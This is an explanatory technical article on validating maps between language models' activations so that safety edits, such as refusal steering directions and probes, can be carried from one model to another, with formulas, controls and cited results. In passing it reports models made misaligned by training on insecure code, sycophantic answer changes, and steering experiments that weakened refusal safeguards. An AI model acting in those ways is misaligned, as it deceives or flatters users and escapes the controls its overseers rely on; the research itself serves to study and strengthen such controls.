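# Validating maps between models' activations before using them to transfer safety edits

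## Carrying a safety edit from one model to another

A safety edit is a change to a language model's internal computation intended to make its behaviour safer, for instance by making it refuse harmful requests more often. Researchers usually find such an edit by studying one model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A second model computes different numbers, so the edit does not work there unchanged. Researchers can instead fit a map, a function that predicts the second model's activations from the first's, and apply it to the edit. Nobody has studied the edit in the second model, so how far to trust it there depends on the map.

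### What an edit acts on

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them up through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds, for each token, a vector of a few thousand numbers. That vector is the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer keeps the activation it receives and adds something to it. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write this as

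h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)),

where h(l) is the activation at layer l and F(h(l)) is the layer's own output. The running sum is the residual stream. Every later layer works from that sum, so a vector that an experimenter adds at one layer can affect all the layers above it.

Much of the work on steering, the practice of editing activations, assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, a conceptual paper arguing that steering is a way of adapting models, rely only on a weak form of this assumption, that approximate linear structure is common enough for interventions to work in practice. The simplest way to find a direction is to take two sets of prompts that differ in the concept and subtract one average activation from the other. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability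 Is Not Model-Specific*, build a refusal direction r this way. They subtract the average last-token activation over 128 harmless instructions from the average over 128 harmful ones, then rescale the difference to length one. To make a model refuse more, they add αmr to the activation at every token position of one layer while the model writes its answer, where m is the typical length of that model's activations and α sets the strength.

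An edit can also take a direction away. If d is a direction of length one that goes with some unwanted behaviour, the product d·h measures how far the activation h extends along it, and

h′ = h − (d·h)d

removes exactly that part and leaves everything perpendicular to d as it was. This is removal by projection. It is a special case of a rule that Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) use in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, h′ = h + (z − d·h)d, which sets the component along d to any chosen value z. Removal is the case z = 0.

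A vector that detects a concept well may not be the best one for steering. A probe uses a vector w to compute a score w·h from the activation h, and a high score indicates that the concept is present. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions, from the one that best separates two classes of text to the plain difference of means, in three models and for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. Steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A good detector gives less weight to dimensions in which examples of the same class vary widely, even where the concept lies partly along them. Steering has to move the activation from one class towards the other, including along those dimensions.

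### Why a direction cannot simply be copied

Suppose someone has found a refusal direction in Llama-3.2-1B and wants to make the same edit in Llama-3.1-70B. They can't use the vector directly, because an activation has 2,048 numbers in the smaller model and 8,192 in the larger one. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) discuss this mismatch in size in *Thinking in Different Spaces*.

Having the same number of dimensions in both models would not help much. Training starts from random values, and nothing ties the hundredth number in one model to the hundredth number in another. Two networks could hold the same information with one space rotated relative to the other, and a direction copied number by number would then point somewhere arbitrary. Scale also differs between models. In the models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension within a class of texts is about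 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Depth differs too, with 16 layers in the small Llama and 80 in the large one, and the halfway points of two models may not serve the same function. Armstrong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction produced no refusals at a quarter or half of its depth, at any strength they tried, but produced refusals on every test prompt at three quarters.

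Hence the map. The experimenter runs both models on the same prompts, records the paired activations x (source) and y (target), and fits a rule y ≈ Mx + b, commonly by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. A steering direction is a difference between activations, so the offset b drops out:

(Mx₁ + b) − (Mx₂ + b) = M(x₁ − x₂).

The carried refusal direction is therefore Mr, rescaled to length one. A probe has to score activations from the target, so the natural approach is to translate them back into the source's space with a reverse map, y to Ny + c, and apply the source's probe w there. In the target's coordinates, the carried probe is Nᵀw. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, N is fitted separately and is not the inverse of M, which does not exist when the two spaces differ in dimension. Good results with carried probes are therefore evidence about N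 rather than M, the map that carries steering directions.

In the running example the edit arrives almost intact. Armstrong and colleagues measure this as recovery,

recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀),

where E_native is the effect of an edit built in the target itself, E_carried that of the edit brought over from the source, and E₀ the level with no edit. For refusal, the effect is the share of 64 harmless test prompts that the model declines. A model ordinarily answers such prompts, so refusals register the push of the edit clearly. The large Llama's native direction makes it decline 71% of them, and the direction carried up from the small Llama reaches 101% of the native effect. (The study also weakened refusal; all the refusal figures here are for strengthening it.)

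### Why anyone wants to do this

New models appear quickly, and each probe or steering direction is built for one model's activations. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) say that one reason to look for maps between models is that rebuilding these tools for each release takes more and more work.

Small models also take much less computation to study, and Bello and colleagues propose them as a sandbox for larger ones. Chen and colleagues measured one such saving. They trained sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into many simpler features, on a larger model, starting from autoencoders carried over from a smaller model. Reaching a given high accuracy took 30% to 50% less computation than starting from scratch, even counting the computation for the map.

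Mapping also saves labelling work. The map can be fitted on unlabelled text, so a concept already labelled for the source model doesn't need to be labelled again for the target. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that a direction for picking correct answers to science questions, carried over from the source, is about as useful as 25 labelled questions in the target.

Refusal doesn't show this last benefit well. A refusal direction needs only prompts labelled as harmful or harmless, and with 16 of each, the target's own direction has 97% of the full native effect, compared with 103% for the carried one. There is therefore little practical reason to carry it. Refusal is still a good test case, because the native edit is easy to build and the carried edit can be measured against it. For an edit that is hard to rebuild, that comparison may not be available, and trust in the map has to rest more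 on other evidence.

### The hope that models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best-known reason to expect a simple map between two separately trained models. They propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions. In their data, language models that predict text better also agree more with vision models about which items resemble each other. This agreement reaches only 0.16 on a measure whose maximum is 1, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or real difference. Bello and colleagues make a more specific claim that bears directly on transfer: if two models share a tokenizer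 and training data, a linear map plus an offset should connect some layer of one to some layer of the other.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores rise by chance alone as models get wider and as researchers search over more pairs of layers. They corrected for this by shuffling which items were paired to measure the score expected by chance. After the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity in more capable models largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. That agreement is less than ideal for transfer, because a map can preserve near neighbours while bending straight lines, and a steering direction is a straight line. However, the study compared language models with image and video models, and two language models may well have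 more in common.

If the hypothesis holds in a strong form, we can reasonably expect a good map to exist for a given pair of capable models. But a map fitted on a particular few thousand prompts may not be that map, and the target's later layers may not respond to a direction as the source's do. Armstrong and colleagues infer a similar limit from their results. Their models have activations of similar shape, yet a map fitted on one kind of text transfers little of a tool that depends on another kind.

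### Five claims about a map

When someone reports that two models "align", they may mean any of these:

1. Similar shape: the two sets of activations have a similar geometry, as measured by a score such as CKA (centered kernel alignment), which runs from 0 to 1.
2. Good prediction: the map predicts target activations on prompts that played no part in fitting it. The usual measure is held-out R², the share of their variance that the map accounts for.
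3. A working hybrid: the target still functions when its later layers receive mapped activations in place of its own, a test known as model stitching.
4. A matching effect: the carried edit changes behaviour as much as the native edit does.
5. A specific effect: meaningless directions of the same size do not do the same, and the edit does little damage elsewhere.

Each needs its own test. A user of a safety edit cares about the last two. Similar shape, good prediction and a working hybrid are easier to measure, but they do not imply a matching effect.

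CKA compares the shape of two models' activations without using a map, so for a given pair of layers and set of prompts it has the same value whichever map is fitted later. Like any score that ignores the map, it can't distinguish maps with high recovery from maps with low recovery, and recovery depends heavily on the map. The 11 models in the study by Armstrong and colleagues have an average CKA of 0.84 at middle depth, against 0.01 when the prompts are mismatched, so the similarity is real. Yet their average recovery for refusal is 2% with a map fitted only on school mathematics problems, 54% with one fitted on ordinary questions, and 102% when the fitting data also include unlabelled prompts of the kind that define the refusal direction.

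A deeper reason is that two networks can hold similar activations and use them differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove for simple two-layer linear networks that similar representations can occur without similar function, and the reverse. These networks are far simpler than language models, but they show that neither similarity can in general be inferred from the other. In language models, Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that a probe trained on one model to predict whether its answer would be correct also worked on other models, with 66% accuracy. Removing the corresponding directions by projection changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. This suggests that a concept can be readable across models without giving a way to change their behaviour. The evidence is not strong, because always guessing the more common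 outcome already scores 62.9%, and the projection may have missed much of what the models use.

Prediction and stitching tests typically each give a map one overall score, but the same map can carry one edit well and another badly. R² adds up errors over all dimensions and gives most weight to those that vary most. In the large Llama, refusal is a single direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and a map could get that direction wrong with almost no drop in R². In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps for 20 pairs of models and used mapped activations from a stronger model to correct a weaker one's mistakes. The maps accounted for about half the variance on a benchmark of truthful answers, and the share of mistakes corrected ranged from 14% to 50%. The quality of the fit was essentially uncorrelated with the correction rate (about −0.07). That experiment blended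 in whole activations rather than adding a single direction, so it only resembles carrying an edit.

The same gap shows up with stitching. Chen and colleagues fed mapped activations from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into the upper layers of the 2-billion-parameter version, and the hybrid's prediction loss rose by a modest 8%, from 2.52 to 2.73. They then transferred steering vectors between the two models to switch the language of the answers. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own, and for others it hardly worked. A hybrid can also work for the wrong reasons. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that a map trained to make the hybrid's outputs correct may be "overly forgiving", because it can exploit quirks in how the receiving model reaches its decisions.

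A transferred edit can match the effect of a native one even when the map isn't responsible. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) tested four models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. A direction carried from one model to another reduced the unwanted behaviour by up to 46 percentage points, but random directions and directions orthogonal to the intended one did about as well, because a hard enough push in any direction can disrupt a behaviour. The refusal experiments of Armstrong and colleagues pass this comparison, since their control directions recovered at most 1% of the native effect.

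Even a specific direction can disturb behavior it was not meant to change. Ostermann and colleagues note that models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so a push along one may shift others. Sadeghi and Becker measure this side effect on neutral sentences, as the average KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions) between the model's next-token predictions with and without the edit. They caution that two edits with the same score on neutral text can still disrupt a particular task to different degrees. In the refusal example, the outputs stay coherent, with at most 0.4% of steered answers degenerate on average. But the experiment measures success by how many harmless requests the model refuses, and those refusals would count as damage in a deployed model.

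## Fitting a map between two models' activations

Four of those five claims are about a particular map, so it matters how the experimenter fitted it. Every step, from selecting the texts to testing the map on new ones, involves choices, and some of them determine whether a transferred edit works.

### Collecting the paired activations

The texts used to fit a map usually carry no labels. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts, using each of 6,400 Wikipedia sentences once whole and once cut in half. Chen and colleagues used 180,000 passages of web text. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred probes between six models from four families with maps fitted on as few as 600 sentences.

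Next come the layers. A common rule pairs layers at the same relative depth. Sudakov and colleagues write it as

ℓ_s = ⌊(L_s / L_t) · ℓ_t⌋,

where L_s and L_t are the numbers of layers in the source and the target, and the brackets mean rounding down. For the 16-layer and 80-layer Llamas, layer 60 of the large model pairs with layer 12 of the small one. Alpman and Altun fixed 60% of each model's depth in advance, which kept them from picking whichever layer happened to score best. Chen and colleagues instead chose a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for its closest match. Their search used SVCCA, a score that drops each model's low-variance directions and measures how strongly the remaining ones correlate.

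The next choice is which token positions to use. Many studies take the last token of each text, since only its activation can draw on the whole text. The first token is a poor choice because its activation can be an outlier that dominates a least-squares fit. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared five small models of different designs, and in three of them the first token always had the largest activation in the text. The paper averaged over all tokens rather than using a single position.

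Models with different tokenizers split the same text in different places, so their tokens don't pair up one to one. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, solve this by stepping through both token sequences in parallel and adding tokens to whichever stretch is shorter until both spell out the same text. They then pair the activations at the last token of each stretch.

The token positions used to fit the map should resemble those where the edit acts. Chen and colleagues tried to transfer steering vectors for following formatting instructions between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with weak results. They had computed the vectors at the last token of the prompt, where chat models place special markers, but had fitted the map on web text without such markers. They suspect the map never learned to handle these markers, though some of the vectors also came from only about ten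 pairs of examples.

Finally, the experimenter subtracts each model's average activation and often rescales the activations too. Rescaling helps because the effect of a given ridge penalty depends on the size of the activations, which differs greatly between models. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), a study of maps between languages, avoids this problem by setting the penalty to one hundredth of the average eigenvalue of XᵀX (defined below), so the penalty scales with the data.

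Averages and any other preprocessing should use only the training texts. Gabriel and colleagues at first included the test texts when reducing the number of dimensions, which inflated their accuracy in every case, though only by 0.007 to 0.019.

### Ridge regression and rotations

Write the centred source activations as the rows of a matrix X and the centred target activations as the rows of Y. Ridge regression picks the M that minimises

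‖Y − XMᵀ‖² + λ‖M‖²,

where λ sets the penalty. The solution has a closed form:

M = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, b = ȳ − Mx̄,

with x̄ and ȳ the average activations.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain what the penalty does. They analyse probes, but each row of M is itself a regression of one target coordinate on the source activation, so the algebra carries over. Take a principal direction of the source activations, with variance σ² and covariance c with the quantity to predict. Over n examples, its weight is

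c / (σ² + λ/n).

Suppose a direction in the source activations barely varies, with σ² = 0.0001, and by chance has a covariance of 0.001 with the target. Plain least squares gives it a weight of 10, while ridge regression with λ/n = 0.1 gives it a weight of about 0.01. Without the penalty, a map can therefore give large weights to chance correlations in low-variance directions.

The penalty that gives the best predictions may not be the best one for editing. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, then swapped the activations' components along the probe's direction between two people to see whether the model's answer changed accordingly. The unpenalised probe had a lower prediction error than a heavily penalised one (0.067 against 0.251), but swapping along its direction did no better than making no edit. Using the penalised probe's direction roughly halved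 the swap's error. Experimenters usually choose the penalty strength λ by how well the map predicts, as Sadeghi and Becker did, so a map for steering may well need a stronger penalty than this method selects.

Orthogonal Procrustes is a much stricter method. It allows only a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so the map Q has to satisfy QᵀQ = I. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so in

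‖Y − XQᵀ‖² = ‖Y‖² + ‖X‖² − 2 tr(QᵀYᵀX)

only the last term depends on Q. If YᵀX = USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, the best choice is

Q = UVᵀ.

If the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, Q embeds the smaller space in the larger one without distortion. When mapping from the larger space to the smaller one, Q drops the extra dimensions.

A rotation may map activations well between copies of the same architecture. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy of the tiny model Pythia-70m and applied it to other copies trained from different random starting weights. The autoencoder reconstructed their activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single Procrustes rotation, the share of variance it explained came within 0.025 of its score on the original copy. There is much less reason to expect a rotation to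 work between models that differ in width, depth and training data.

### Fewer texts than dimensions

A linear map between two spaces of 2,048 dimensions has 2,048 × 2,048 coefficients, about 4.2 million. Gabriel and colleagues fitted maps of up to this size by least squares on 128 texts. For the largest maps, those texts supply only about 262,000 equations, or one for every 16 coefficients. Infinitely many maps therefore reproduce the training pairs exactly, and a perfect fit on them is no evidence that a map will work on other texts. On unseen texts, though, mapped activations identified the right text among 32 candidates from the other model 82% of the time in one set of texts and 85% in another, compared with 3% by guessing.

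Both facts follow from which of the many solutions the fit returns. Least-squares software normally returns the one with the smallest coefficients, and ridge returns nearly the same one when the penalty is small. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, the fitted map sends every direction outside the span of the training activations to zero, as *Fair Fact-Checking* points out for ridge. The part of each activation inside that span can be enough to tell 32 texts apart.

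Mapping a steering direction requires more than that. After centring, 128 activations span at most 127 of the 2,048 dimensions, so a random direction would have only about 6% of its squared length inside that span. Real steering directions aren't random, so more of their squared length should lie inside it. But the map discards whatever lies outside, and because the experimenter then rescales the mapped direction to length one, the result doesn't show how much was lost.

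Using a rotation doesn't solve this, because 600 centred sentences can determine it in at most 599 dimensions. Alpman and Altun drop the remaining dimensions. *Fair Fact-Checking* counts it as an advantage that a rotation discards nothing, but a full rotation would map those dimensions to directions that the data don't determine.

### Learned maps and learned layer pairing

A small neural network can also serve as the map. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tried one of the form

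f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It predicted slightly worse than a linear map. An autoencoder is another option: an encoder turns the source activation into an intermediate code, and a decoder turns the code into a target activation. Ognev and colleagues trained four models of about a billion parameters to share one such code, made up of many features of which only a few are active at once. Reconstructing one model's activations from another's code worked better than the best linear map in all twelve ordered pairs.

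Adding v to the source activation x always changes a linear map's prediction by Mv, whereas it changes a network's prediction by f(x + v) − f(x), which depends on x. A network therefore gives no single transferred vector to inspect. For this reason, Sudakov and colleagues translate the receiving model's activation into the model where the edit was found, apply the edit there, and map the resulting change back. Errors in both maps then affect the outcome.

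Their method, MATCHA (October 2026), also learns which layers to pair. Each target layer ℓ has a learned vector q, called a query, and each source layer j has a key k, computed from its activation on the current text. The weight of source layer j in predicting target layer ℓ is

α(ℓ, j) = softmax over j of (q_ℓ · k_j / √d),

where d is the length of these vectors and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. MATCHA averages the source layers with these weights, then applies a linear projection and a small network, both shared by all layers. The weights can change from text to text.

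Sudakov and colleagues compared this with fixed pairing across 42 ordered pairs of seven models, using 1,030 training conversations and 300 test prompts. The table shows how often the mapped activation's nearest neighbour was the true target activation.

| Method | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear regression per layer, relative depth | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
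| MATCHA's shared map, relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| MATCHA with learned pairing | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

Learned pairing helps in every column. The first two rows also show that, with so few texts, the fitting method matters at least as much as the pairing, except when mapping from smaller to larger models. Restricting each target layer to a single source layer made the results worse, as did using the same weights for every text.

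The gains shrink closer to behaviour. Compared with the best fixed pairing, the overlap between the top five next tokens predicted from mapped and from true activations rose by only 0.005 to 0.014. Carried probes for detecting false answers improved from 0.647 to 0.683 between models of similar size, from 0.654 to 0.658 from larger to smaller, and from 0.664 to 0.693 from smaller to larger. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. (The study's steering test weakened safeguards.)

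### Testing the map on unseen texts

Held-out R² compares the map's errors with those of a constant guess:

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²,

where ŷ is the map's prediction and the sums run over texts that played no part in the fit. A perfect map scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a map that does worse than the average scores below 0.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval tests whether the map preserves enough information to identify the text. The experimenter maps a source activation and finds the target activation at the smallest angle to it. The retrieval succeeds if both come from the same text. The success rate depends on the number of candidates. When Zhou and colleagues added their training sentences to the pool of test sentences, the success rate of their rotations fell from 89% to 78%.

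A map can do very well on retrieval and badly on R². Suppose that, after centring, it predicts 3y whenever the true activation is y. Every prediction points in the right direction, so retrieval is perfect, but every error is 2y, so R² = 1 − 4 = −3. A plain rotation cannot rescale activations, so it has this problem whenever the two models' activations differ in size.

Conversely, a map can have a high R² and still lose the edit's direction. In the middle layers of the four transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, two directions held at least 98% of the variance, so a map that got only those two right and predicted the mean along all the others would have an R² of at least 0.98.

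Zhou and colleagues found that retrieval accuracy and squared error can favor different maps in real models. They took language models each trained on a single language, fed them matching sentences, and fitted maps for 36 pairs of languages. Rotations retrieved the right sentence 89% of the time, against 81% for unrestricted linear maps, but had much higher squared error (0.689 against 0.439). Zhou and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted map lowers its error by shrinking some axes more than others, which changes angles, while a rotation preserves them. Rotations aren't always better at retrieval. Gabriel and colleagues found them better than least squares at the final layer (91% to 93%, against 82% to 85%) but far worse between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model (26% to 40%, against 56% to 67%), which is where steering experiments are mostly done.

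The shuffled-pairs control tests whether either score reflects a real correspondence. The experimenter keeps both sets of activations but scrambles which belongs to which, then fits the map again. A score that depended only on the overall shape or size of the two sets would survive the shuffle. *Thinking in Different Spaces*, by Armstrong and colleagues, reports that shuffling lowered the average R² across 20 model pairs from about 0.50 to −0.22. The shuffled R² is negative because the refitted map has learned accidental correlations, which make its predictions on new texts worse than guessing the average.

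A map that carried only coarse information, such as whether a text is prose or computer code, would beat this control, because shuffling destroys that information too. Gabriel and colleagues ran into a related problem when they compared which kinds of text their models represent as similar. The correlation was 0.91 with code and foreign-language text included and 0.81 without them, and shuffling the category labels still gave 0.63 on average. Shuffling only among texts of the same kind would be a stricter control for a map.

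### One rule for steering directions, another for probes

A steering direction v is a difference between activations, so it moves forward through the map and becomes Mv.

A probe w needs the reverse map, which estimates the source activation as Ny + c. The probe gives that estimate the score

w · (Ny + c) = (Nᵀw) · y + w · c.

The last term is the same for every text and doesn't affect their ranking. The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw.

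A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Let the map double the first coordinate and halve the second, and let N be its exact inverse:

M = [2, 0; 0, ½], N = [½, 0; 0, 2],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Take v = w = (1, 1). The steering rule gives Mv = (2, ½) and the probe rule gives Nᵀw = (½, 2). The angle between them is about 62 degrees.

Using the wrong vector as a probe changes the scores. The source activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) both score 4 on the original probe. They map to (6, ½) and (2, 1½), and the correctly carried probe still scores both at 4, but the vector (2, ½) scores them at 12.25 and 4.75. When the map stretches an axis, a push along that axis has to grow with it, while a probe has to give the axis less weight to keep its score unchanged.

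For a rotation, the inverse equals the transpose, so Nᵀ = M and the two rules agree. For example, both rules send (1, 1) to (−1, 1) under the quarter turn M = [0, −1; 1, 0]. If the map also rescales all vectors uniformly, the two results differ only in length. For any other invertible map, the two rules give different directions for at least some vectors.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the rules in practice and found the largest differences in pairs involving Gemma. Probes carried into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes under the probe rule, but between −10% and 17% under the steering rule. Steering directions carried out of Gemma had 62% to 81% of the native effect under the steering rule, but between −13% and 7% under the probe rule. The steering rule worked better for steering in all twelve comparisons.

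Alpman and Altun report that ridge, kernel and neural-network maps fit their texts better than a rotation but carried probes worse, even with up to 20,000 sentences. They attribute this to uneven shrinking of the kind Zhou and colleagues describe. Sadeghi and Becker, using the probe rule, found that ridge did about as well as a rotation in ten of twelve cases and clearly better in the other two. Alpman and Altun's formula for carrying a probe applies the forward map, which is correct for a rotation. If they also used it for ridge, the formula would account for part of ridge's poor results.

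The evidence on using rotations to write into a model is mixed. Alpman and Altun limited their study to probes because preliminary attempts to write rotated activations or weights into the target failed the criteria they had set in advance. But when Zhou and colleagues replaced activations for one country's name with rotated activations for another, taken from the English model, the probability of the second country's capital rose in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Linear maps did worse. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with rotations.

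### Probes carry over better than steering directions

To compare the two uses fairly, Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering directions between the same models, using a separate rule for each. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little below the middle. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on all six ordered pairs of models, for twelve cases in total. For probes, they measured the share of the native probe's above-chance AUROC that the transferred probe kept. For steering, they divided the effect of the transferred difference-of-means direction by the effect of the target model's own, under a fixed limit on side effects.

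The carried probes kept 81% to 91%. The carried steering directions reached 44% to 93% of the native effect, less than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. The study had decided beforehand to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. Nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between these thresholds. Two showed strong sharing of both the probe and the steering direction, and only one showed strong sharing of the probe but weak sharing of the steering direction.

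The count of 11 overstates the difference between the carried probes and steering. The native probes were close to perfect, and at that level a probe can become much worse at separating the classes with little change in AUROC. On a scale that corrects for this, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the native probes' ability to separate the classes and beat steering in 9 of 12 cases. The twelve cases also share three models, so an oddity in one model affects eight of them.

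Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps. Their held-out R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. R² on neutral text was also a poor predictor of which edits would still work after transfer. It was highest for maps into Gemma (0.69 to 0.70), yet truthfulness steering was weakest there, at 44% and 53% of the native effect. Truthfulness steering reached 64% and 69% in Qwen, where the maps' R² was only 0.53 to 0.56.

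A carried direction also doesn't have to resemble the native one to work. The two sentiment directions carried into Gemma were roughly perpendicular to Gemma's own direction or pointed slightly away from it (cosines of −0.02 and −0.17), yet they had 70% and 72% of the native direction's effect. Rejecting carried edits because of a low cosine would have ruled out both.

The case closest to a safety edit is a direction that makes a model say more often that it doesn't know. On questions where a model's wrong answers were unstable, the carried direction produced 30% to 79% of the native direction's increase in abstentions. Carried probes for the same concept kept 89% to 96% of above-chance performance.

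Even a well-carried probe can fail if the concept is about the model's own behaviour. Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, labelled by whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user. AUROC fell from 0.78 for native difference-of-means probes to 0.71 for carried ones. Where the user's stated view contradicted the correct answer, nearly all the loss arose because the two models changed their answers to agree with the user on different prompts, which a better map wouldn't fix.

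### Training both maps together

Instead of fitting M and N separately, Chen and colleagues trained them together, for pairs of models from the same family, by minimising

‖Mx + b − y‖² + ‖Ny + c − x‖² + α‖N(Mx + b) + c − x‖² + α‖M(Ny + c) + b − y‖².

The first two terms are the ordinary prediction errors. The other two penalise a round trip that doesn't return to its starting point. Setting α = 1 worked well. A trip from the smaller model to the larger and back raised the smaller model's prediction loss by less than 1%. The reverse trip raised the larger model's loss by up to 13%, since the smaller space cannot hold everything in the larger one. The two rules can give different results even when the maps are trained to undo each other. In the 2 × 2 example, the carried vectors differed even though N was the exact inverse of M.

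In their language-switching test, they transferred a difference-of-means vector for each language between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and counted how many of 163 answers were in the intended language. They recalculated the steering strength in the receiving model, so this step still needed text in each language. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B |
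|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One pair of maps transferred German almost perfectly in both directions but failed to transfer Czech in either. Greek transferred in part to the smaller model and hardly at all to the larger one, so success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other. Recovery, the transferred vector's effect divided by the native vector's, can be misleading when the native vector is weak. For French in the larger model, the native vector hardly worked, so the transferred vector had more than seven times its effect. That ratio mainly reflects the weak native vector, not the quality of the map. Chen and colleagues cap such ratios at 1.

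Languages that appear more often in web text tended to carry over better. One possible reason is that the maps were fitted on web text, which may have contained too little Czech or Latvian. Another is that rare languages are probably also rare in the models' own training data, so the two models may represent them less alike to begin with. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

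## CKA and other similarity scores

The maps may have failed on Czech and Latvian because the two models represent those languages differently. Researchers examine this possibility separately using similarity scores, which compare two models' activations on the same texts without fitting a map. The best known is CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced for comparing neural networks. Such scores take little compute and give a single number, but a high score is not evidence that an edit will carry over, except in special cases.

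### How CKA works

Run both models on the same n texts, subtract each model's average activation, and write the results as the rows of two matrices, X for the source and Y for the target. The product XXᵀ is an n × n table of dot products between texts. An entry is large if the source's activations for two texts point the same way. YYᵀ is the same table for the target. Both tables have n rows and n columns even if the models differ in width, so we can compare them entry by entry. Linear CKA treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

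CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator doesn't look like that of a cosine, but multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up gives tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), which equals ‖YᵀX‖².

Rotating the source activations by Q leaves the score unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying all activations by one constant also leaves it unchanged, because the constant cancels, and subtracting the averages removes any shift. However, stretching a single axis changes the score.

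Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, so the relative variance along different directions carries information that a score should use. They also proved that a score which ignores every invertible linear transformation is useless when the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are texts. In that case, some such transformation turns almost any set of activations into any other, so the score has to be the same for all of them.

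To test the idea, they trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. They then matched each layer to the layer in another network with the highest similarity score. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for scores based on canonical correlations. On transformers the gap was much smaller, and every score they tried did reasonably well.

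Kernel versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of similarity. The RBF kernel, exp(−D²/2σ²) for two activations at distance D, is close to zero when D is much larger than σ, so a small σ makes the score depend mainly on close neighbours.

### Other scores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the direction in each space along which the two models' activations correlate most strongly, then the next best pair, and so on. Averaging the squared correlations gives a score. Its relation to CKA is easiest to see from the principal components. Let uᵢ be the source's i-th component, written as a list of values over the texts and scaled to length one, and let λᵢ be proportional to its variance. Let wⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the target, and p the smaller number of dimensions. Then

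CCA = Σ (uᵢ·wⱼ)² / p,

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·wⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²),

where the sums with both indices run over all pairs of components. CCA counts every component equally, and CKA weights each by its variance in both models. SVCCA, which Chen and colleagues used to pair layers, is a compromise that drops the low-variance components and applies CCA to the rest.

Procrustes distance is the squared error that remains after the best rotation,

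‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖⁎,

where ‖·‖⁎ is the sum of the singular values. If we first rescale both sets to total size one, it runs from 0 (identical up to rotation) to 2.

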